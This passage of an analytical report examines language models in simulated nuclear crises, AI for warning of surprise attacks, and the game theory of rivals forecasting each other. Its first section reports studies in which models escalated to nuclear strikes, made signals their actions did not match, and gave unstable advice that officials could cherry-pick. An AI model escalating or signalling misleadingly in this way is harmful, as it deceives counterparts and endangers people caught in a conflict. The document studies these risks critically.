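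The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Limited sanctions scored 20, all-out conventional war 100, and a nuclear strike on a single military target 450. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95% of the games. The table shows the share of its 14 games in which each model reached each level.

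| Model | Nuclear strike or higher (450+) | Threat to destroy cities or higher (850+) | Full nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne counts actions at 450 and above as nuclear use, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. The first column therefore somewhat overstates how often models fired nuclear weapons.

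The models' signals were often misleading. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which gave rivals reason to trust it. At the nuclear levels, it usually went further than it had signaled. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. After an action at the nuclear levels, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of choices.

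The game's rules partly explain this result, which Payne finds alarming. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss. Fighting destroyed armies, but players got no credit for preserving them, so compromise offered little of the benefit from avoiding war that creates Fearon's bargaining range. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, leaders were told that backing down would set off a cascade of defections among their allies, and in another that "success requires decisive nuclear action."

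### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline, and in the other 12 the side with more territory at a fixed turn won. GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. It reached 450 or higher in one of its six games without a deadline, counting those against itself, and in all eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

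On the last turn of the simulated race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude. It described a nuclear strike as extremely dangerous but justified it on the grounds that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It launched the strike and won. Human leaders who gamble for resurrection, taking extreme risks to avoid a likely defeat, reason in much the same way.

Deadlines may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios with a deadline also included the most frightening ones, in which leaders faced the fall of their government or an imminent nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, and each comparison draws on only a few games.

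### Forecasts that failed when behaviour changed

On a scale that runs to 1,000, Claude's forecasts missed the rival's action by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. All three averages exceed the 80 points that separate limited sanctions from all-out conventional war. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the rival's action 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%.

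The models forecast well when their rivals kept behaving as before, but they could be badly wrong when a rival changed its behavior near a deadline. In one game that ended on turn 12, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11, close to the five points it needed to win outright. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through, which Claude interpreted as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game.

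Gemini made a similar mistake in a game about the survival of its government. GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced, so on turn 19 Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes on military targets. In another game, Gemini warned that its rival's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real attack, but still forecast only a threat.

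A model can forecast well on average and still sometimes badly underestimate its rival. Claude's forecasts fell at least 200 points short of the rival's action 6% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemini and 11% for GPT-5.2.

### How accidents caused the worst outcomes

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear levels, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on the model's estimate of how likely a misunderstanding was. Only the side that had the accident was told that the action was accidental.

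Accidents happened in 86% of the games. If the risk of an accident is 10% each turn, a leader who spends seven turns at the nuclear levels has a 52% chance of at least one.

A model reached full nuclear war three times, twice because of an accident. Before the accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one case and several limited strikes (725), which it described as "controlled," in the other. Full war is one step above the warning on the escalation scale and three steps above the strikes, so an accident could turn either into an attack on cities.

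Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, on turn 4 of the scenario in which leaders read that the enemy was about to launch and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the same scenario, Claude noted significant gaps in the available intelligence and began by pulling its forces back to their starting positions.

### How other tests compare

Concern about escalation by language models began with two studies in 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All the models escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis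 between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results of both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera's game to test whether simple changes in set-up would make a model escalate less. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each action from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation. One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Another added a short instruction to think about balancing objectives against risk, or about ways to de-escalate.

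| Set-up | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to balance objectives and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

No nuclear actions occurred in the runs with the de-escalation instruction. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They ran each set-up ten times with a single model, and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their other aims. The instruction also offers little protection against an aggressive government, which would write its own.

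The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asks models for a single decision instead of having them play a long game. It gave eight models from American and Chinese developers 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed country to avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them. The researchers asked each model every version of each question five times.

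The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

These models look far more restrained than Payne's, but the two tests count different things. Payne counted whether a model reached a given escalation level at any point in a game that could last 40 turns. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions would use them at least once in 33% of 20-turn games. GPT-5.2 was in both tests, so differences between models cannot explain all of the gap. Payne's game also rewarded escalation, while the benchmark did not keep score.

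The models' answers in the benchmark often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The answers also varied by country. Averaged across models, 31% of recommendations were nuclear for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in policy, since models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

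Wording had a smaller effect. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option increased nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by about 4 for two others. The language a model reasons in can also matter. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

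### From the model's choice to a leader's decision

None of these tests shows that AI advice would make a human leader more likely to attack. Payne's models gave the orders themselves, and the benchmark recorded recommendations that nobody had to accept or reject. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which reports similar experiments, does not claim that models behave like human leaders or states. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so nobody knows whether a rate of 8% to 23% is high.

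Long games also make it hard to tell what caused a decision. *The Prompt War* (2025) raises this objection and instead asks models about a single military intervention, varying seven factors, including the probability of victory, public support and expected casualties. This method can isolate which factors change a model's answer, but it leaves out the rival's response.

A leader who receives aggressive advice may reject it. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, the West Point cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice, and leaders would probably resist a recommendation to threaten nuclear war more than the cadets resisted a label on an aircraft. Researchers could test this by giving some officials a model's advice in a simulated crisis, giving others none, and comparing their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of how people and models work together.

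Unstable answers are a more immediate problem because they help an official who already wants to escalate. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in ten, an official who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and can show the leader only that answer. Rewording the question or switching models gives the official more chances.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that promise does not cover the information those humans receive. People made every decision in the operation against the Chinese ship, and they prepared to board because they believed a false report. Payne's models received an accurate record of what each side had done and how much territory it held, so his games could not test how a model or a leader handles a false report.

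## Can AI put an end to surprise attack?

Strategic surprise means an attack that opens a war and finds the victim unprepared. Before such an attack, the victim's government has usually received true reports and done too little about them. AI can help intelligence services notice the signs of an attack sooner, but in most of the famous cases the victim had already noticed them and its leaders thought they meant something else.

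### Why armies in plain sight still surprise people

In 1941 American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes, and it usually foresaw Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) explains that the attack still succeeded because the clues to it were scattered among government agencies and mixed with others that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Wohlstetter called the useful clues signals and the misleading ones noise. Washington Examiner's *A Slow Pearl Harbor* quotes her as writing that the United States failed to foresee the attack "because of a plethora of irrelevant" materials.

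Some warnings also never reached the people who needed them. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) recounts that the US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November, but the army's intelligence staff in Hawaii never received it because the commanders had orders to tell as few people as possible. On the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu detected the Japanese aircraft about an hour before they arrived. The duty officer assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to ignore them.

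False alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. The American intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that many of the warnings had been correct when their sources gave them. But after so many warnings, the French and Dutch did not alert their forces for the attack that came on 10 May 1940. Something similar happened in Israel in 1973. Israeli commanders thought war with Egypt more likely in May than they did in October. The political scientist Richard Betts reports in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility when no attack came in May. He could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

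An attacker on land has to gather troops, fuel and ammunition near the border, and the victim can usually see them. But a build-up can have several explanations. When American satellites showed Iraq massing its forces near Kuwait in 1990, officials in Washington, Kuwait and Israel thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing to win an oilfield. In 1973 Israel took Egypt's build-up for an exercise, since Egypt held one near the Suez Canal every year. Two days before attacking, Egypt announced that 20,000 of the reservists it had called up were going home. Israeli intelligence thought Syria's build-up was defensive, because Israeli pilots had just shot down 12 Syrian aircraft and Syria had reason to fear more attacks.

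Leaders may also reject a warning they understand. Betts (1982) argues in *Surprise Attack* that this is the main reason surprise attacks succeed. Stalin had ample warning of the German invasion in 1941, but he believed he could avoid it by not provoking Germany, so he sent Germany more raw materials and forbade patrols across the border.

### Thirteen out of thirteen

In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, written in 2024 for the Israeli think tank INSS, the historian Azar Gat lists 13 attempts at strategic surprise in the 20th century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. All 13 succeeded, and Gat says the list is complete. He doubts that groupthink or the personalities of intelligence chiefs can explain this record, because the attempts succeeded even though these factors varied from case to case.

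Gat's list may leave out attacks that warning prevented, because an attacker who sees that the victim is ready can wait for a better moment or give up. Gat replies that historians know the century's wars too well to have missed failed attempts, and that an unbroken record would be astonishing even if attackers do choose their moment. The second part of his reply is weak, because governments that attack only when they still expect to surprise the victim should nearly always succeed. Grabo notes that governments sometimes change the date of an operation solely because it may have leaked. An intelligence service whose warning lets its country mobilise in time may get no credit, because a warning that makes the attacker cancel looks just like a false alarm, as Betts noted in 1978, citing the historian Avi Shlaim.

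Thirteen cases are also too few to show that surprise always works. If it succeeded 90% of the time, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of 13 successes in a row. Surprise does not guarantee victory either. Germany and Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all achieved it and lost the wars that followed.

In March 2025 the intelligence scholar Avner Barnea answered Gat in INSS's *Strategic Surprise*. He objected to treating surprise as inevitable and gave examples of warnings that had worked. Israel's foreign intelligence service foresaw the fall of the Shah of Iran a year ahead, which gave Israel time to stockpile oil, and its domestic service uncovered a plot by Jewish extremists to destroy the al-Aqsa Mosque. But neither case contradicts Gat's record, because neither was an attack by one state on another. Barnea also argued that Israel had ignored the main reforms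 that two inquiries recommended, while the United States and Britain kept reforming their services. Continued reform may be good advice, but the United States misread Iraq in 1990 after decades of it.

Gat answered that surprise had succeeded regardless of what the victim's intelligence services were like, but he thought warning could partly work. In the weeks before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence saw the Syrian build-up and wrongly concluded that Syria did not mean to attack. The army still raised the number of tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177 as a precaution. During an alert earlier that year, when no attack came, it had also moved a reserve armoured brigade to a camp nearer the front. Gat believes these steps saved the Golan, so the earlier alert was useful even though it damaged Elazar's standing.

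### What AI can improve

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) judges a warning by whether analysts understand the threat in time, whether their message reaches the right people, and whether leaders act on it. AI should help most with the first two. Grabo describes analysts in a crisis who receive more reports than they can read, leave foreign newspapers untranslated, and rely on memory because they have no time to search the files. Current language models can translate and search all of this material within minutes.

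Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) make the fullest case for using AI in this way in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint study by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They saw promise in using AI to track many more signs of rising risk and to quickly outline what might happen after a shock such as a coup. These outlines could be especially valuable for regions that intelligence services usually neglect. The study compares the approach to mapping dry wood in a forest, which shows where a fire would spread but not when someone will strike a match.

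The study reviewed models that forecast over different periods: years for political instability scores, months for scheduled events such as elections, and only days or weeks for where violence would break out. The long-range scores were often of little use to officials, who don't need a model to know that Niger is less stable than Denmark. The study's more impressive examples were Raven Sentry, which the US military used to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and a commercial system that reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the Taliban attacked often enough to give a model plenty of examples to learn from, and one correct forecast of an invasion could be luck.

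In their April 2025 study, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises. That finding is now out of date on forecasting skill, since the best systems match superforecasters on short-range public questions. But the two obstacles they identified still matter. The first is the scarcity of consistent data on wars, though newer models ease this somewhat because they can reason from ordinary reports that nobody has sorted and labelled. The second is the difficulty of predicting what a single leader will decide, where greater skill helps less if the leader has shared the plan with almost no one.

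On land, detection is the part of warning that has failed least often. Better detection could matter more at sea and in the air, where attackers can hide their preparations more easily. In 1941, Japan's carriers crossed the Pacific in radio silence while stations at home sent false messages to suggest that the ships had not left. Modern satellites and software that searches their images would make that voyage much harder to hide.

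AI could also combine clues that different agencies hold, as nobody did before Pearl Harbor. But it can combine only what those agencies share with it. In 1941 the army and navy kept secrets from each other to protect their sources, and agencies today have the same reason to do so.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose attacks come on 1 day in 1,000, and an AI system raises the alarm on 99% of those days and on 1% of quiet days. Over 100,000 days, the system would catch 99 of 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms on the 99,900 quiet days. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, would be correct.

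| How often attacks come | Correct alarms in 100,000 days | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |

One attack in 1,000 days is about one every three years, which is more than almost any country faces. If attacks came once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, 99 out of 100 alarms from the same excellent system would be false. It would raise nearly four false alarms a year, so an officer who served for 27 years would see about 100 of them and, on average, one correct alarm.

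Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, later described the problem with two parrots. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue one predicts peace. After thousands of quiet days, people would stop listening to the red one. Betts tells of a British official who was said to have denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming, and to have boasted of being wrong only twice.

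The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting skill, barely penalises a forecaster who always predicts no attack. If attacks come on 1 day in 1,000, that forecaster scores 0.00100, where lower is better. The system that catches 99% of attacks would score about 0.00091 if it gave the correct probability each day. A government choosing a warning system therefore needs to know how many attacks it misses and how many false alarms it raises, as well as its average score.

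A second system can help much more if its errors are independent of the first one's. In that case, the chance of attack rises from 9% after the first alarm to about 91% after the second. But if both alarms are based on the same planted document, the second adds no evidence. Grabo calls this false confirmation, and it would be a constant danger if several agencies bought systems built on the same language model.

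As with the Soviet alarm in 1983, a warning that is probably false can still be worth acting on. The more harm a response does, the higher the chance of attack must be to justify it. Suppose a night alert does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 100 units if an attack came. The alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 1%, so an alarm that is right 9% of the time easily justifies it. If calling up all the reserves does 30 units of harm and would prevent the same 100, the chance has to be above 30%. Grabo thinks that even an estimated 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet.

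Officials often want to wait for certainty, but waiting can be fatal. Copple describes a meeting where American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as an unambiguous sign of war, and disagreed more at the end than at the start. She recommends plans that start from ambiguous warnings. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which uses Pearl Harbor as its example, models an analyst who revises the odds of an attack as signals arrive and has to choose between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. AI could revise those odds much faster, but the missing evidence may still take days to appear.

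### Secrets, deception and closed minds

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks the hope of ending surprise with AI is an illusion. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) argues that AI will lack important data because countries such as North Korea remain hard to spy on and secrecy rules keep much of what agencies do learn out of reach. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) adds that rivals will use their own AI to feed false information to the systems watching them. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports a US Special Operations leader's warning that such deception makes a large war more likely.

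Egypt's exercises show why this could work against a machine. A system trained on activity along the Suez Canal between 1968 and 1972 would have learned that Egyptian troops gather there every year and then go home, which is what Egypt was deliberately teaching Israeli analysts. Axelrod (1979) points out in *The rational timing of surprise* that a government usually risks exposing a double agent or a broken code when it uses one to achieve surprise, so it has to decide whether to save it for something more important. A rival may therefore let a warning system be right about minor matters for years and deceive it only when planning a war, so a good record in quiet years offers little protection.

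Brenner also warns against predicting from the past. In 1962, after a 38-day gap in American spy flights over Cuba, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing. He expects a system trained on historical data to make the same error. That is a real danger for any forecaster, human or AI, who starts from historical frequencies, as the best AI systems often do. But these systems also use current reports, and an analyst can ask one to list ways a rival might break with precedent.

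Brenner's argument about closed minds is stronger. In 1973 Israeli intelligence believed Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft and enough Scud missiles, so Zeira watched Egyptian airfields while Egypt prepared to cross the canal with ground troops. Brenner's recent example is President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. He also writes that senior American officers refused in 1941 to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought one too improbable. Copple, however, reports that the navy's games about a war with Japan had opened with exactly that attack and that an admiral in Hawaii had warned of one in December 1940, though neither led commanders to expect it.

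An AI system with a long public forecasting record might persuade a leader who would ignore a junior analyst. Grabo writes that in nearly every warning failure someone had been right and had not received a proper hearing, and an AI system could make sure that such views reached leaders. But someone also predicts war in most years when none comes. Betts was sceptical in 1978 of appointing an official to argue against the prevailing view, because such remedies create new problems. If an AI system dissented every day, leaders would soon stop listening to it.

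Brenner shows that surprise will not disappear, but his argument allows that it could become much rarer. He accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasts and that a few more hours or days of warning are valuable. Even a few hours mattered in 1973. On the eve of the war, an Egyptian informant, Ashraf Marwan, told Israel that the attack was coming, and Israel began to mobilise its reserves the next morning. Marwan knew because he was close to President Sadat. An AI system could have helped Israel judge his report, but only a human source or an intercepted message was likely to reveal what Sadat had decided.

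### When a warning arrives before anyone understands it

Faster alarms can also be dangerous. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, Dennis Phua argues that AI will speed up detection far more than interpretation, so leaders will feel pressure to act before they understand what has been detected. He cites the large military exercises China held around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Governments could follow the ships and aircraft, but they could not tell whether China was sending a message or preparing to fight.

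A government's precautions can themselves alarm its rival. Extra surveillance may look like a search for targets, and talks with allies like the start of a coalition. If the rival reacts, the government must interpret new movements, some of which it caused. Grabo saw the same risk in large-scale mobilisation, which may deter an attacker or provoke a strike that would not otherwise have come.

Holding back is also risky. On the day the 1973 war began, Israel had already received a warning, but it kept its tanks away from their forward positions along the canal until too late because it feared Egypt would take the move as preparation for an Israeli attack.

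Phua suggests asking four questions before responding to an AI warning: can the other side see the response, can the government reverse it, does it create commitments that are hard to undo, and does it close off options before anyone understands the situation? Putting guards on alert for a night does well on all four, while moving an armoured division to the border does badly on most of them. His argument rests on reasoning and older cases, such as the Soviet false missile alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. In both cases, people had time to doubt the warning. He does not claim that AI has yet caused such a crisis.

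### Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

American and British intelligence warned of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months before it came, and the United States then made its warning public. Gat says the United States even gave the date, which Russia later put back by two days, and he suspects it had a source inside the Russian leadership. On 19 February 2022, according to Copple, Russian forces were setting up field hospitals near the border, which an army seldom needs for a bluff. The governments of France and Germany still did not believe that President Putin meant to invade, and Ukraine's own leaders thought he was trying to frighten them into concessions. The invasion surprised some governments even though all of them could see the same troops.

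Israel had much of what it needed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. More than a year earlier, its intelligence services had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack, known as Jericho Wall, and dismissed it as "aspirational". Hamas had rehearsed crossing the border in exercises it showed on television, which Israeli analysts thought were meant to keep its fighters ready and motivated. The night before the attack, Israel picked up signs of unusual activity. But it had no informer among the thousands of fighters preparing to attack, and commanders did not order even the standard dawn alert.

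Barnea thinks they looked only at the probability of an attack, which they judged low because they believed Hamas was deterred. They should also have asked how bad it would be if they were wrong. An AI system might have connected the plan, the exercises and the signs that night, and raised its estimate from almost nothing to a few per cent. That would have been enough to justify a dawn alert, if the commanders were willing to act on such a low probability. Better warning could have saved more lives here than in the other case, because the border was so poorly defended and the first precautions would have taken so little effort.

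Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite accurate public warnings that it would. Surprise is only one source of an attacker's confidence. Suppose a cautious leader attacks only when the chance of success is above 80%. A public warning stops the attack if losing surprise cuts that chance from 90% to 60%, but not if it cuts it only to 85%. Putin seems to have thought that Russia could win without surprise, so a warning about his plans gave him no reason to change his mind.

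Warning can still limit the damage from an attack it doesn't prevent. Ukraine moved some of its aircraft and air defences shortly before the invasion, which helped them survive the first strikes. A small country facing an overwhelming neighbour may gain much less. Grabo gives the example of Czechoslovakia in 1968, where no amount of warning would have changed the military result.

If AI makes armies harder to hide and their movements easier to interpret, it will discourage attackers who need surprise to win. It will do less to discourage those who expect to win without surprise. Others may turn to attacks that need little visible preparation, using missiles, drones or lightly armed fighters like those who crossed from Gaza into Israel in October 2023.

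## What happens when rivals forecast each other?

If an attacker knows that its victim uses AI to watch for an attack, the attacker can use its own AI to predict what the victim's system will report, and plan around it. The victim can then try to predict the plan. When both sides forecast each other like this, better forecasting may help neither, or it may frighten them into a war that neither wants, though under some conditions it reassures both.

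### Holmes, Moriarty and two targets

In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London towards Dover, where he can catch a boat to safety. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, follows in another train. Holmes can get off early, at Canterbury, and should do so if Moriarty expects him at Dover. But Moriarty can foresee this and stop at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. Moriarty can foresee that as well, and the reasoning never ends. The economist Oskar Morgenstern discussed the chase in 1928. As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Morgenstern argued that year that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing one can make it false.

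Holmes can't escape the loop by being cleverer, since Moriarty can copy every step. In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann published a solution in which each man uses a mixed strategy, choosing at random with the right odds. With the payoffs they assumed, Holmes should get off at Canterbury 60% of the time, Moriarty should go to Dover 60% of the time, and Moriarty would catch Holmes 48% of the time.

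A military version works the same way. Suppose a defender can guard either a harbour or an airfield, and an attacker can strike only one. An attack on the guarded target fails. The table shows the attacker's gain, which equals the defender's loss.

| | Defender guards harbour | Defender guards airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on harbour | 0 | 6 |
| Attack on airfield | 3 | 0 |

If the defender guards the harbour with probability d, attacking the harbour gains 6(1 − d) on average and attacking the airfield gains 3d. These are equal when d is 2/3, and the attacker then gains 2 on average wherever it attacks. By the same reasoning, the attacker should choose the harbour only 1/3 of the time. The harbour is worth twice as much, but the defender guards it more often.

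If the defender has an AI system that knows the attacker's odds exactly, the system's best forecast is a 1/3 chance of an attack on the harbour. That forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Knowing the odds doesn't help the defender, who loses 2 on average whichever target it guards.

Learning the result of the random draw is much more valuable than learning the odds. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Knowing that an opponent plays each move a third of the time is useless, but anyone who can predict each move wins every round. In the two-target game, an attacker who knew where the guards were each time would gain 6 a third of the time and 3 otherwise, for an average of 4 instead of 2. An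 attacker could therefore gain more from a spy in the defender's headquarters than from any improvement in forecasting.

The limit on forecasting holds only if one side's gain is always the other's loss, both sides randomise, and neither learns the other's random choice. Governments often don't randomise, because commanders have habits and few would choose a landing beach at random. If the defender guards the harbour 80% of the time, an attacker who notices can always attack the airfield and gain 2.4. AI that finds patterns in old deployments would help most against a predictable rival. The natural defence is to become less predictable, as states do when they deliberately keep their level of arms uncertain.

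### Can a forecast allow for its own effects?

A reflexive prediction is a forecast that changes the behaviour it forecasts. Contrary to Morgenstern, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster can sometimes allow for this change. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) writes their condition as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast and p is what happens after people react to it. A correct public forecast is a value P* for which R(P*) = P*.

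Suppose a government publishes the chance of a raid on a border post, and sends more guards the higher the forecast is. The true chance is 70% if it publishes 0% and sends nobody, and 10% if it publishes 100% and sends the most guards. If the true chance falls in a straight line between those points, it is R(P) = 0.7 − 0.6P for a forecast of P, and a forecast of about 44% matches the true chance. Even if the line is not straight, the true chance starts above the forecast and ends below it, so the two must be equal somewhere unless the true chance jumps.

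The proof requires R to be continuous (to have no jumps) and the outcome to stay within fixed limits. Palacio-Vera adds that to find the right forecast, the forecaster must also know how people will react to it, including how much they will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

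Military decisions often do jump from one option to another. Suppose the government sends guards only when the forecast chance of a raid is 50% or more. The true chance is then 70% after any forecast below 50% and 10% after any other, so no single forecast is correct. Perdomo shows that randomising can get round this problem. The government could publish 49% two-thirds of the time and 51% the rest of the time. Raids would then follow about half of all forecasts, so the forecasts would look well calibrated to anyone who grouped the two nearly identical numbers together. But Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass such tests and still explain none of the variation in what happens. The method also learns from repeated forecasts and their results, and it needs about four times as many to halve its error, but rivals do not have hundreds of wars to learn from.

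Rivals also fall short for other reasons. They usually keep their forecasts secret, seldom know how the other side would react, and may try to make a forecast wrong if they learn of it. In the two-target game, the only forecast that can stay correct once published is the 1/3 chance of an attack on the harbour. If the defender published a higher chance and guarded the harbour accordingly, the attacker would switch to the airfield.

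Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, such as savers in a bank run. An attacker choosing a target is like the drivers. Two states that each fear a first strike are more like the savers, because a forecast of attack gives each a reason to attack.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

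In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether such fears could build on each other even between two rational players.

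Suppose two states face these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to this state |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 |
| This state strikes and the rival holds back | −10 |
| The rival strikes and this state holds back | −100 |
| Both strike | −60 |

Neither wants war, since peace is the best result for both. Let q be the chance that the rival strikes. Holding back is worth −100q on average, and striking is worth −10(1 − q) − 60q, or −10 − 50q. Striking becomes the better choice once q is above 20%, so even a state that is 79% sure its rival will hold back does better by attacking.

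Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, called this threshold the critical risk. It equals the cost of striking needlessly, divided by that cost plus what striking saves if the rival does attack. In this example it is 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Ellsberg argued that the best way to raise it is to have a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. If both states move their missiles to submarines, striking needlessly might cost 80 instead of 10, and a simultaneous exchange 95 instead of 60, so striking would save only 5 if the rival attacked. The critical risk would then be 80 / (80 + 5), or 94%, and neither side would have a good reason to attack unless it forecast a higher chance than that of being attacked.

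Ellsberg's example of a mistake was a proposal to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would do little to deter the Soviet Union, which could easily destroy them by attacking first. But they would be very useful in an American first strike, which would make waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union and lower its critical risk.

Schelling (1980) found that when two players calculate and both know the basic risks, fear does not build up gradually between them, and the chance of war either stays where it began or becomes a certainty. Suppose each state has a 5% chance of attacking by accident or out of madness, and both know it. If 5% is below the threshold at which the other side would strike first, neither has a reason to strike and each knows this about the other, so the risk stays at 5% a side. If one state's basic risk were 21%, above the threshold, the other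 would decide to strike, the first would foresee this, and both would attack.

### When fear feeds on itself

Feedback is gradual when fear changes the chance of an attack instead of forcing a choice between attacking and waiting. Schelling's burglar and householder may shoot because they are nervous, and each becomes more nervous as he watches the other. In a government that decides by vote, a few more members may vote for an attack as the threat rises, without guaranteeing a majority.

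Warning systems can have the same effect even when nobody panics. A system may miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. A government that grows more afraid will accept weaker evidence of an attack, so it misses fewer real attacks but becomes more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Schelling warned that even a technical improvement can make both sides less safe if it leads a government to catch more attacks but also accept more false alarms.

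A simple version of the feedback gives each state a 5% basic chance of striking, plus b times its forecast of the rival's chance:

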